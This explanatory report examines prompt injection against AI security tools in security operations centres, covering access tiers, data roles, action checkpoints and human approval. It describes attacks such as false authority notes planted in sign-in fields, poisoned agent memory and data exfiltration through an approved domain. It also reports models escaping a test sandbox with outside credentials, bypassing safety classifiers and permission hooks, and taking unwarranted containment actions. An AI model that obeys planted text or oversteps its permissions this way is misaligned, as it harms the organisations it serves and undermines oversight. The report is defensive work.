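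Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Each includes Mythos as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that vary by tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
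| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Also proof of testing work, such as certifications or a redacted report | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in, API keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
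| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. Anthropic checks identities and evidence itself but relies on the organisation's attestation for controls such as background checks. Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

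According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn down an organisation if its main business falls outside defence or if Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Most SOC work doesn't require special access. Anthropic lists alert triage among the tasks that anyone can do with its generally available models. An analyst is more likely to be blocked when examining malware or checking whether an exploit works.

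Companies that sell AI security tools face extra restrictions. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for those whose customers can prompt the model. This seems to exclude an assistant that answers analysts' questions. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products and refers their makers to a separate partner programme. For now, these programmes mainly concern organisations that build tools for their own use.

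Vetted access can also leave log data with another company. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. If a SOC sends log records to Mythos, a copy is therefore stored outside the SIEM, where the SIEM's data roles don't protect it. A newer arrangement, in private beta in November, stores the text on the customer's own infrastructure.

### Approving the user does not make the logs trustworthy

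Vetting establishes who is using the model. An attacker can still put text in the username field of a failed sign-in, and that text reaches a verified defender's model in the same way as it reaches any other user's model.

The closest test results suggest that the choice between Mythos and Fable has little effect on how often prompt injection succeeds. The Decoder reproduces a chart from Anthropic in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. The gap is too small to show that either configuration is safer. The test used general agent tasks, not security logs, and both models now have successors.

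In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was its most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection, but that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The second finding comes from an audit of general behaviour and may not carry over to log text. But false claims of authority were among the most effective injections in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, so a SOC that adopts Mythos should test separately how it handles them.

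Fewer refusals may also remove a safeguard. If injected text tells an agent to write an exploit, standard refusals might stop it regardless of who wrote the instruction. A tier that permits exploit work for the user could let the attacker's instruction through. Neither company appears to have published a test of this. Until one does, a SOC has good reason to read logs with standard access and keep the looser tiers for work that needs them. Anthropic recommends a separate workspace, role or cloud account for each approval, but this isn't possible on its Team plans, where approval applies to every user.

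Logs often contain exploit attempts, and if one triggered Fable's classifiers, an older model, Opus 4.8, would read the record instead. In the Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, about twice the rate for Fable 5. An attacker might therefore include text that looks like an exploit to steer a record to the more vulnerable model. This risk is hypothetical and may be shrinking. Help Net Security cites Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 produces about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1.

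### Product roles in Security Copilot

Microsoft Security Copilot has two roles, owner and contributor. Microsoft manages them inside the product, separately from the roles that govern data, and neither gives access to security data by itself. They matter for prompt injection because of what they let people connect to Copilot.

| Capability | Owner | Contributor | Effect on an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
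| Start a session | Yes | Yes | Lets the model read records |
| Upload files | Yes | Yes, by default | Brings in text from outside the SIEM |
| Add custom plugins for personal use | Yes | No, by default | Connects more data and functions |
| Change which preinstalled plugins are available | Yes | No | Changes the reach of everyone's sessions |

Some people become owners automatically because of another role they hold. In Entra, these roles are Global Administrator, Security Administrator, Intune Administrator, Entra Compliance Administrator and Billing Administrator. In Purview, Microsoft's data governance product, they are Purview Compliance Administrator, Purview Data Governance Administrator and Purview Organization Management.

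Microsoft uses this inheritance to ensure a workspace always has at least two owners. As a side effect, a billing administrator may be able to change which plugins the SOC's assistant uses. Organisations can change which roles inherit ownership.

Contributor access can also be broad. For new customers, it starts with a group of recommended security roles, whose members already have some access to security data. To remove one role, a customer has to remove the whole group and assign people individually. Microsoft originally gave contributor access to everyone in an organisation, and some older customers still have that setting.

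### A separate role for each data source

Security Copilot reads data through delegated access. When an analyst asks about recent incidents, four steps follow.

1. Security Copilot confirms that the analyst is a contributor or owner.
2. The orchestrator chooses a plugin, such as the one for Sentinel.
3. The plugin sends the query under the analyst's identity.
4. Sentinel checks the analyst's role there and either returns the records or refuses.

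The fourth step happens separately in each data source, and each has its own roles. Microsoft gives these examples.

| Data | Example of a role that opens it |
|---|---|
| Incidents in a Sentinel workspace | Microsoft Sentinel Reader |
| Devices and policies in Intune, which manages company computers and phones | Endpoint Security Manager |
| Purview data | Compliance Administrator |

A compliance administrator can therefore use the assistant with Purview data but needs another role for Sentinel. Even an owner of Security Copilot needs the right role in each source.

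Microsoft states that Security Copilot never goes beyond the access its user already has. Plugins that read websites, by contrast, fetch pages anonymously. They give no access to internal data, but they add more text from outsiders to the session.

### Sentinel's MCP server and Charlotte AI

Sentinel's MCP server makes the same kind of data available to other AI applications, such as a code editor. Microsoft requires users of the server's data exploration tools to have at least one of three Entra roles: Security Reader, Security Operator or Security Administrator. This applies to people and to programs with their own identities. According to Microsoft, a second set of tools, for triage, follows the user's existing permissions.

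Security Reader is a read-only Entra role that applies across Microsoft's products, while Microsoft Sentinel Reader can be limited to a single workspace. An organisation that wants to connect one analyst's editor to one workspace may therefore have to grant more read access than the task requires.

One of the server's tools finds relevant tables, another lists the available workspaces, and a third runs any valid KQL query and returns the raw results. Microsoft describes the query tool as suited to focused investigation rather than bulk export, but this description does not restrict access.

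In Microsoft's example, a user asked the agent for the three users most at risk. The agent found four relevant tables, including one of sign-in logs, and wrote a query that failed. It corrected the query by itself, ran it and then ran another for more detail. Repeated querying is useful in an investigation, but it also means text in the first results can influence every later query.

The server's entity analyser is a narrower tool that takes a user or web address and a time window, and returns a verdict with supporting details. Microsoft requires both a data role and the Security Copilot contributor role to use it, because each analysis uses paid computing capacity. An attacker whose injected text steered a model to this tool could waste money or expose details about one user, but could not use it to run a query of their own.

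CrowdStrike likewise states that Charlotte AI works within its users' existing permissions. Both this and Microsoft's claim for Security Copilot are vendors' descriptions of their own products. A customer can check either claim by signing in with a narrow role and asking for data outside it. This tests whether the tool stays within the user's permissions when the request is honest. If the data source enforces those permissions, they should hold equally for an injected request.

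### One sign-in record, two readers

Suppose an attacker writes a false note in the username of a failed sign-in, attributing the attempts to an approved security test. The attacker adds a request that the summary include Microsoft Defender's list of the company's unpatched computers.

An analyst opens the record in Security Copilot. The analyst is a contributor and has the Microsoft Sentinel Reader role for one workspace. Later, a Security Administrator with the same Sentinel role opens the record too. In this example, the model follows the injected text both times.

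| What the injected text can reach | Analyst | Security administrator |
|---|---|---|
| The wording and verdict of the summary | Yes | Yes |
| Other records in the same Sentinel workspace | Yes | Yes |
| Data in other Microsoft security products | No | Yes, wherever the product accepts the administrator's role |
| Sentinel's MCP server, if the person connects another AI application | No, because the role is below the minimum | Yes |
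| Security Copilot's settings | No | Only by persuading the administrator to change them |
| Changes to other systems | No | Only where a connected tool offers the change and the role allows it |

Defender refuses the query for the analyst, so the list never enters the model's context. For the administrator, the query would probably succeed and the list would appear in the summary.

The attacker still needs a way to get the list out, such as a link that the reader opens, a tool that sends messages, or a plugin that requests a web address containing the data. A tool with broad read permissions is much safer if it has no such route, so teams should count the ways for data to leave as well as the data sources when they work out a tool's reach.

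The false note works equally well on both readers because it requires no permission beyond the one used to retrieve the record. Either reader might close the alert after seeing it. Data roles therefore limit theft and unwanted changes much more than they prevent an attack from being hidden. Lowering the role of a triage tool that only reads alerts and returns a verdict may barely reduce the most likely harm.

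### An authorised query with an attacker's purpose

The administrator's case is an example of the confused deputy problem. The name comes from an old case in which a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, had permission to write to a billing file that its users were not allowed to change. A user named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

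In the sign-in example, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The administrator asks for a summary of failed sign-ins.
2. Sentinel checks the administrator's role and returns the record with the injected text.
3. The model, following that text, asks Defender for unpatched computers.
4. Defender checks the administrator's role and returns the list.

Both permission checks worked correctly. The administrator is entitled to both sets of data, and Defender cannot detect that an outsider prompted the second query. Role-based access control compares an identity with a resource and does not check the purpose of a request.

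The problem also complicates any later investigation. Because the query ran under the administrator's identity, Defender's records would attribute it to the administrator. To find the real cause, an investigator would need the assistant's process log and the text the model read just before the query.

A narrower role reduces what the attacker can gain, but the same mismatch remains within that role. Removing the mismatch would require checking where the request came from. CaMeL and FIDES do this by tracking which data influenced each tool call, and policies on individual tool calls can approximate this check.

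### Inherited roles and standing identities

Carefully defined tiers can still lose much of their benefit because of how people and programs acquire access. For example, the Security Administrator role automatically includes access to Security Copilot, so an organisation might, for convenience, give analysts that role when they need only the assistant. Microsoft advises against this and recommends assigning the Copilot role to a security group instead. This matters for prompt injection because a Security Administrator's session can also reach everything else the role allows.

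Agents are harder to limit because they work without a user present. Microsoft Security Copilot has two kinds of agent identity. A "managed identity" is an account created for a program, and a "captured user" identity carries a particular person's permissions.

| | Managed identity | Captured user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting permissions | Those an administrator assigns to the agent | Those the person already has |
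| If the person changes jobs | No effect | The agent may gain or lose access |
| In the audit record | The agent's own name | Probably the person's name |
| Main risk | A broad grant that nobody reviews | Permissions unrelated to the agent's task |

A managed identity is the better choice for most agents, provided that someone keeps its permissions narrow. Either kind of identity gives an attacker opportunities that a human user does not, because the permissions are available at any hour and an outsider can often start the agent. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, for example, reads emails that an attacker wrote and an employee reported, and it may resolve the incident based on its analysis of them.

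Microsoft says that none of the six agents it describes takes an irreversible action, since an analyst can easily reopen a closed incident. That is true of the incident's status, but someone first has to realise that the closure was wrong. If an intruder copies data in the meantime, reopening the incident won't undo that.

The same agents have a memory, and permission to write to it deserves as much care as permission to read data. Authorised users give feedback in ordinary language, and the agent applies it to later cases. Microsoft's example is a note that emails from a named training supplier are legitimate unless the linked page contains malware. Planting such a note would be useful to an attacker because it would affect how the agent treats every later email from that sender.

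Microsoft lets the administrator choose who may give feedback and inspect, edit or delete what the agent has stored. But the agent doesn't confirm how it has interpreted a note, and the interface doesn't flag conflicting notes. An analyst who copies a false explanation from a summary into feedback could turn one successful injection into a standing rule, even if the attacker was never given access to the agent's memory.

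An agent may also find permissions that nobody meant to give it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

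No injection was involved, and the design encouraged escapes, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. They do show that an agent can have more access than its list of assigned roles suggests. An assessment of that access should also count an administrator's key left in a configuration file on the agent's computer.

### Shared sessions

Sharing a Security Copilot session can bypass a data role without any attack. An analyst can send a colleague a link to the session, and the colleague needs only the contributor role to read it. According to Microsoft's documentation, Security Copilot does not check the colleague's access to the underlying data. If the session used Intune, the colleague can read the full results without access to Intune.

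The permission check took place when the analyst ran the query, and the answer is now a separate copy. A shared session includes all its prompts and responses, even those added after the analyst shared it, so a link sent to share one answer also exposes the rest.

Only a session's creator controls who can open it, and forwarding the link doesn't give anyone else access. Recipients can read the session but not continue it, and they must belong to the same tenant, the organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud. But in a company that still gives everyone contributor access, an analyst can share a session with almost any colleague.

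Injection makes this more serious in two ways. In the earlier example, the list of unpatched computers would be in the administrator's session, and sharing it would give the read-only analyst data that Defender had blocked. Sharing also spreads a false explanation to colleagues, who may trust a summary from a senior administrator more than a raw log entry and cannot check it without access to the data source.

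### Reducing what a session can reach

The most direct way to keep shared results from exposing restricted data is to check permissions each time someone retrieves a result, including when they open a saved or shared answer. The product would record the sources used for each answer and hide the answer from readers without access to those sources. Security Copilot does not do this for shared sessions, so a team can start a new session for anything it intends to share and keep sensitive queries out of that session.

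Access checks should sit in the data source rather than in the agent or its instructions, because the source can then reject a query however the agent behaves. In internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission hooks (checks in the software around an agent), and very rare cases in which it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

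Temporary elevation limits how long a strong role is available. An administrator works with a read-only role, activates the stronger one for a particular task and loses it after a set time. If the administrator needs the stronger role for two hours in a 40-hour week, there would be about a 5% chance that it is active when the tool reads injected text at a random point in that week.

The true figure would probably be higher, because administrators elevate their access during incidents, when they are also reading the attacker's records. Elevating mid-session is particularly risky because injected text may already be in the model's context. Administrators can avoid this risk by starting a new session, without the raw records, before they elevate.

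Narrow saved queries limit what the model can look up. For example, the SOC can offer a tool that returns one account's failed sign-ins over the past day, instead of a tool that runs any KQL. The model supplies only the account name because the software fixes the rest of the query in advance, as with a parameterised database query. Injected text could still make the model look up the wrong account, but it could not make this tool read the email logs.

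| Remedy | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check at every retrieval | Results reaching people without a data role | Injected queries within the user's own role |
| Temporary elevation | The time during which a strong role is available | Attacks that arrive during an incident |
| Narrow saved queries | The data that one tool call can return | False explanations, and wrong values in the query |

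Saved queries suit routine work better than open-ended investigation, where the analyst doesn't know in advance what to look for. A SOC could limit its automatic triage agent to saved queries and reserve free-form KQL for sessions where a person reviews each query. Security Copilot's promptbooks can't replace saved queries, because they save prompts and may still leave the model to write the queries.

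### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how much access tiers reduce the harm from prompt injection in an AI security tool. The log experiments by Pandey and Bhujang, by Shah, and by Karanjai and colleagues compared models, prompts and filters, but not the results of the same attack under different data roles.

The closest evidence comes from CaMeL, which stopped far more attacks with its policies on than with them off. Unlike ordinary access roles, those policies depend on where data came from, so the result probably overstates what roles alone would achieve.

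An organisation can establish part of the benefit of access tiers without an experiment. If Defender rejects every query from a read-only analyst, an injection cannot retrieve Defender data through that analyst's session, whatever its success rate against the model. The organisation can use its role assignments to list which data an injection could reach through each session. It cannot use them to determine how much harm an injection could still do within those permissions, especially through wrong verdicts, or how often people and agents hold broader roles than their work requires.

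## Limits on actions and human approval

Data roles determine what an AI security tool can read. Many tools can also close alerts, block addresses, isolate computers from the network or send messages. Microsoft points out that an injection can bias a summariser's output, but can trigger an action if the target is an agent. An analyst who doubts a summary can check the log, but an isolated computer is already offline by the time the analyst hears about it.

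OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. For an assistant that drafts reports, that outcome is a misleading report. For an agent that closes alerts by itself, it is an intrusion that nobody investigates, even though the agent changed only a status field.

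### A ladder from search to unattended response

The table arranges a SOC tool's possible actions, with a suitable permission, check and means of reversal for each.

| Step | Permission | Check before the action | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and summarise | Read access to named data | The data source checks the caller's role | None for data that has leaked |
| Draft a response | Nothing beyond read access | A person decides whether to carry it out | Discard the draft |
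| Close or downgrade an alert | Status changes on low-severity alerts | Software confirms the reason from a record that outsiders cannot write to | Reopen the alert, although the lost time is gone |
| Send a message | A fixed list of recipients | A person approves any other recipient | None |
| Block an address | Entries in one block list | Software compares the address with the original record and a list of exemptions | The block expires by itself |
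| Isolate a computer or disable an account | Ordinary computers and accounts | Independent evidence and a person's approval | A tested release command |
| Respond unattended | A short list of reversible actions, with hourly limits | All the software checks above | Automatic release, and a switch that stops the agent |

One product may offer several of these steps. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service does not mean approving everything it can do, because searching tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company carry different risks. Microsoft recommends "least agency" as well as least privilege, since an agent with few permissions can still cause harm if it makes too many decisions on its own.

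The bottom step still carries some risk. Reading sensitive data changes nothing in a system, but it can lead to a disclosure that the company cannot always undo. The order of the steps is only a rough guide to severity. A wrongly closed alert can permanently end an investigation, which usually matters more than a ten-minute block on one address.

Many products treat closing an alert as an administrative step, so teams can easily overlook it. A SOC that requires approval for isolation but lets a playbook close alerts, as in Google's example, is protected against disruption but still exposed to prompt injection that closes alerts about real attacks.

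### How readily agents take action

An agent with response tools may use them too quickly even when nobody has deceived it. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this in a simulated SOC. The agent could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains and reset users, while a simulated attacker moved from a phishing email to stolen credentials, other computers and then the company's data. Each episode lasted at most 15 steps, and every scenario contained planted text.

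Barnes ran 40 episodes on each of four models and scored the actions they took, ignoring what they wrote in their reports.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containments preceded by trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
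| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |

According to Barnes, the models always identified the real threat when they acted, but they failed by also acting against other targets. In a real company, those extra actions would have taken legitimate services offline.

A rule requiring trusted evidence about the target would have stopped 46% to 62% of the containments, including some correct ones. The rule would not have been enough by itself, because DeepSeek looked for trusted evidence most often and still had the second-highest rate of wrong containment. A check also has to establish that the evidence supports the action.

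Barnes counted an injection as successful when a tool call contained a value from the planted text, such as a domain name. Text that fitted the incident succeeded in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the model, while blunt overrides succeeded in at most 7%. Wrong containment was much more common than successful injection, so many of the wrong containments probably came from the models' tendency to act rather than from injection. An attacker who wants to disrupt a company may only need to put alarming data where such an agent will read it.

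The results apply to one kind of incident, and all four models now have successors. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have made the models more likely to use them. Barnes did not penalise the models for failing to contain an incident, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks that persuade an agent to do nothing.

### Actuator hijacking

Nguyen studied the more direct attack, in which log content makes an autonomous SOC take a harmful action. He calls it actuator hijacking, after the engineering term for the part of a machine that turns a signal into movement. The attacker only has to cause activity that a monitored computer will log, which requires no access to the SOC.

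Nguyen's 2026 study used a deployed detection-and-response system in which a model read logs and its decisions changed a firewall. He describes the study as the first end-to-end demonstration on such a system. He divides the attacks into five categories, including suppressing detections, making the SOC block its own systems and corrupting incident records. The automated test covered eight scenarios from four of these categories.

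Three of the eight scenarios ended in a harmful action without defences, and none did with the full defence. In one of the three, the system blocked the network gateway, the device that connects a network to the outside.

The defence is to require that every argument in a privileged tool call (a value such as the address to block) come from a trusted field that software extracted from a record and labelled with its origin. Arguments cannot come from the model's free-text reasoning, because planted text may have influenced it.

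Eight scenarios are too few to measure how well the rule works. A defence that let through one attack in four would still block all eight about 10% of the time. Nguyen also acknowledges that he tested only one model in one deployment. The study is convincing evidence that the attack is possible, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

Checking arguments also does little to prevent alerts from being closed wrongly. A request to close an alert has one main argument, the alert's number, which is genuine even when the reason for closing the alert is false. The policy therefore has to check the reason too. If the model's reason is an approved security test, for example, software can look for that test in the SOC's own register.

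### A policy that refuses by default

A checkpoint between the model and its tools should enforce Nguyen's rule. A default-deny policy refuses every tool call that no rule expressly permits.

1. The model proposes a call in a fixed format, with the action, the target, the reason and the records it relied on.
2. Separate code identifies the caller and the task it is working on.
3. The code checks the target and the other arguments against the company's own records.
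4. It estimates the likely effect, such as how many people would lose service.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. It refuses anything the rules do not cover.

AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote guidance on securing AI agents. AWS's *Agentic security* introduces it as a chapter of the 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, the chapter calls default-deny at the point of the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. It recommends using a policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, to evaluate each call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong.

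Under the guidance, high-impact actions need human approval whatever the model's confidence score, while low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. This works for a SOC only if the team classifies actions carefully. If the team rated closing an alert as low-impact, the agent could close alerts unattended whenever its confidence was high, and an attacker can raise that confidence by planting a persuasive explanation.

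The policy has to run outside the model. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) argues that it is insufficient to show the model a label for the origin of each piece of text and rely on it to refuse untrusted requests. The paper cites adaptive attacks on similar defences and a small test in which a security warning in OpenClaw, an agent program, did not by itself prevent a planted action. In the paper's preferred design, code intercepts each consequential action and refuses it if nobody has classified its type, if it is based on text of unknown origin, or if it exceeds a set budget.

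Microsoft already sells a different kind of checkpoint for agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for creating agents. Before an agent calls a tool, the software sends Defender the planned call, the results of earlier steps and information about the user, and Defender allows or blocks the call. In one of Microsoft's examples, Defender stops an agent from emailing a sensitive file after someone plants an instruction in a shared document. This check appears to look for signs of malice, so a harmful call that looks routine might pass. A default-deny policy has the opposite weakness of blocking legitimate calls that nobody thought to permit. Microsoft's account of the check doesn't include a detection rate.

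### One isolation request, step by step

Suppose a sensor on a finance laptop, FIN-22, records contact with a known malware server, and the triage agent asks to isolate the laptop. Later, the agent reads a web request whose User-Agent header contains a false incident note about an infection on DC-01, a domain controller (a server that handles sign-ins for a Windows network). The agent then asks to isolate DC-01 too.

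| Check | FIN-22 | DC-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller: may this agent request isolation? | Yes | Yes |
| Target: how important is the computer? | Ordinary laptop | Critical server |
| Arguments: does the cited record name this computer? | Yes, in the sensor's own field | Only in text from an outsider |
| Evidence: does a trusted source support the reason? | Yes, the sensor recorded the contact | No |
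| Effect: what would stop working? | One employee's laptop | Sign-ins across the company |
| Decision | Ask an analyst, or allow if the SOC has approved this case in advance | Refuse, and report the planted note |

The caller has permission both times, so an ordinary role check would have allowed both requests. The checks on the target and the evidence change the outcome.

Addington built a checkpoint like this, called Agent-Lock, and presented it in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* at a workshop in February 2026. The model must fill in a form with the action, the target, the supporting evidence and how to reverse the action. Agent-Lock checks the form against the company's computer inventory, identity list and schedule of approved changes. It always blocks the model from isolating or shutting down the most critical systems, and it treats any computer missing from the inventory as critical.

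Several small actions in a row can together cause harm, so Agent-Lock's design also limits how many disruptive actions an agent may take in a given period. It blocks any sequence that would cut the SOC off from its own logs or identity systems. If there are more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, it refers them to a person.

Addington tested the form and the checks on single actions with 50 synthetic incidents, five runs each, using GPT-4.

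| Result | No checks | Fixed form only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action on a harmless anomaly | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action after planted or forged log text | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The fixed form alone made little difference, which makes sense because a harmful request can still follow the form. Agent-Lock's checks added an average of 54 milliseconds, which is negligible when the model takes seconds to respond.

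In a separate test, Addington turned off the check on where the evidence came from, and eight of ten injections succeeded, compared with none when the check was on. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because those eight successes alone would make up 53% of the 15 cases with planted or forged text, yet an agent with no checks at all failed in only 22%. The paper does not explain the difference, so the result supports checking the source of evidence but is a poor estimate of how much protection the check adds.

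The paper's sample code reads the source of the evidence from the form the model fills in, a weakness that a SOC should avoid. A deceived model could name the endpoint sensor as its source when the claim came from a user agent. The checkpoint should instead open the cited record and find which field contains the claim.

Even a sound checkpoint cannot detect every false alarm. An attacker who controls one laptop could make it contact a malware server. The sensor would accurately record this, and isolating the laptop would be correct. The hourly limit matters because an attacker who made fifty laptops do the same could turn the response into an outage.

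### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that makes the agent find private data and send it to them. The SANS and AWS guidance also advises against giving any one component all three.

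Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and covers more kinds of harm. It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

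A SOC agent that investigates logs starts with A and B, because its logs contain both attackers' text and sensitive details. The two rules then differ on several common tools.

| Tool that reads the SIEM | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reports, with no outside connection | Avoids it | Satisfies it |
| Closes alerts, with no outside connection | Avoids it | Needs supervision |
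| Isolates computers, with no outside connection | Avoids it | Needs supervision |
| Sends email outside the company | All three abilities | Needs supervision |

The trifecta concerns data theft, so it does not cover an agent that can isolate every computer but cannot send anything out. The Rule of Two does cover this agent, because isolating a computer changes state. On a strict reading, it also covers closing alerts automatically. A playbook that closes alerts on the model's verdict does not validate the verdict, so it would not count as supervision.

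Preventing outside connections is also harder than it sounds. Looking something up in an outside threat-intelligence service sends data to that service, and a web address in a report can send data out when someone opens it. In Meta's travel assistant example, the agent blocks the second route by visiting only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it constructed.

A SOC can sometimes give up A or B instead of C. An agent that examines malware in an isolated environment, with no company data or credentials, has A and C but not B. A response agent could avoid A if it received only verified values from fixed fields. Meta suggests starting a new session with an empty context when a task needs a different combination. The separation fails if the first session passes a free-text summary to the second, as happened when Seer passed one to Cursor in GhostJacking.

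Neither rule fully deals with false reports. Meta's Rule of Two does not aim to prevent misinformation in the agent's response, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. In a SOC, such misinformation may be the main harm, and a read-only triage assistant that satisfies the rule can still cause it.

### An approved domain and an unapproved account

Many companies use an allowlist to limit outbound connections to permitted destinations. A test by Mandiant shows how an agent can leak data through those destinations. Help Net Security reports that the testers targeted a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software.

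The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and was able to push them to the testers' account because GitHub was an approved domain.

The allowlist worked, but it only controlled whether the assistant could connect to GitHub, and the security of the code depended on which GitHub account would receive it. Any large shared service, such as a file storage or messaging platform, has this problem because the company and the attacker can both have accounts there.

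The testers in the report dealt with the assistant directly, so the case does not show that log text would have had the same effect. But the false claim of authority resembles the planted notes that worked well in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which an outside MCP server is approved after review. Its maintainer later changes the description that tells agents how to use its tool, which makes a finance agent attach a summary of unpaid invoices to each request. Because the agent uses an analyst's permissions and an approved server, the requests may not trigger an alert.

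*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on shared research computers, calls an agent hijacked when content it encounters leads it outside its assigned task, even if every action is permitted. In its example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in one project, and a poisoned job log leads the agent to read another project that the user also belongs to. An allowlist of what the account may do in general cannot catch this, because the limit the agent crossed was set by the task.

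A policy can come closer to that boundary by checking more of each call. In the GitHub case, it could permit only the company's own accounts and only with credentials that the company's software supplies. It could also treat copying an internal repository to any outside account as a separate action that always needs approval.

A sponsored article in SC Media by a Sophos author describes a stricter option called sealed tools. The agent chooses a function and fills in a few values, while a separate program holds the credential, fixes the address and makes the connection. An assistant limited to such tools could not have used the testers' token. The author found no single project that provides all of this, so a SOC would have to build part of it.

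Mandiant also recommends monitoring the order of tool calls for suspicious sequences, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. This monitoring can detect combinations that no single rule forbids, but may detect them only after the data has left.

### Whether human approval helps

A human reviewer can stop an action that software cannot reverse, such as emailing an outsider or deleting a mailbox, so waiting a few minutes for approval is usually worthwhile. Reviewers also know things that the company's records do not contain, such as what was said in a phone call that morning about a server migration.

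But the approver has to see something other than the model's account. An analyst who approved a block based on one of the SpiderLabs summaries would have confirmed the attacker's version of events. Wilson's trials suggest that asking the model to explain itself would not have helped.

Human approval can also fail when approving becomes a habit. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its own rule can fail. In a SOC, the volume of requests could lead to this. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, one analyst spends 6 hours and 40 minutes on approvals. The analyst will soon look for a faster way, and the quickest is to approve requests without checking them. High accuracy may make this worse, since an analyst who has seen hundreds of correct requests has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

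Neither Barnes nor Addington included human reviewers in their experiments, so their results don't show how often analysts would catch a bad request. Meta's warning is a judgement about design, and Meta gives no measurement to support it. Requiring approval does force a pause before an irreversible act, but a SOC should not assume that reviewers will catch most deceptions.

The main argument against requiring human approval is speed, since ransomware can spread while a request waits. Addington argues that if a person must review every decision, the agent only makes recommendations and loses its main advantage. Barnes's results support requiring approval, because most of the tested models took a wrong containment action in more than half of their episodes.

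The disagreement is smaller if the SOC separates actions by how easily it can reverse them. Addington treats interruptions as a limited resource and would not page a person for a low-risk action within budget if trusted evidence supports it. OpenAI would limit automated response to well-bounded containment that the organisation has approved in advance, and leave material or ambiguous incidents to people. An automatic ten-minute isolation of one laptop fits both positions, since an analyst can review it while it is in force.

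Approval also covers only the step being approved. If an agent reads sensitive records and then asks to send a message, a person who refuses the message does not undo the reading. OpenAI notes that the data could still leave by another permitted route.

### What an approval screen should show

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is not enough information. Reviewers in a SOC need more than this, because an attacker may have supplied the reason for the request.

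In the last SpiderLabs test, a failed Windows logon led a model to blame a payroll computer. Suppose an agent then requested approval to isolate that computer, here called PAY-07. The table shows what the approver should see.

| Item | In this example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original record | The logon event, with the real source address and workstation name | The model changed a value |
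| The source of each claim | "PAY-07 appears only in the username and domain fields, which the person signing in typed" | An outsider supplied the reason |
| The exact action | "Disconnect PAY-07 from the network for 30 minutes. One user affected." | The action is broader than the summary suggests |
| Independent evidence | "The sensor on PAY-07 has recorded no suspicious activity in the past 24 hours" | The claim has no support elsewhere |

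Ordinary software should fill in all four items, because planted text could alter anything the model writes. The screen can still include the model's explanation, but below the evidence and labeled as the model's.

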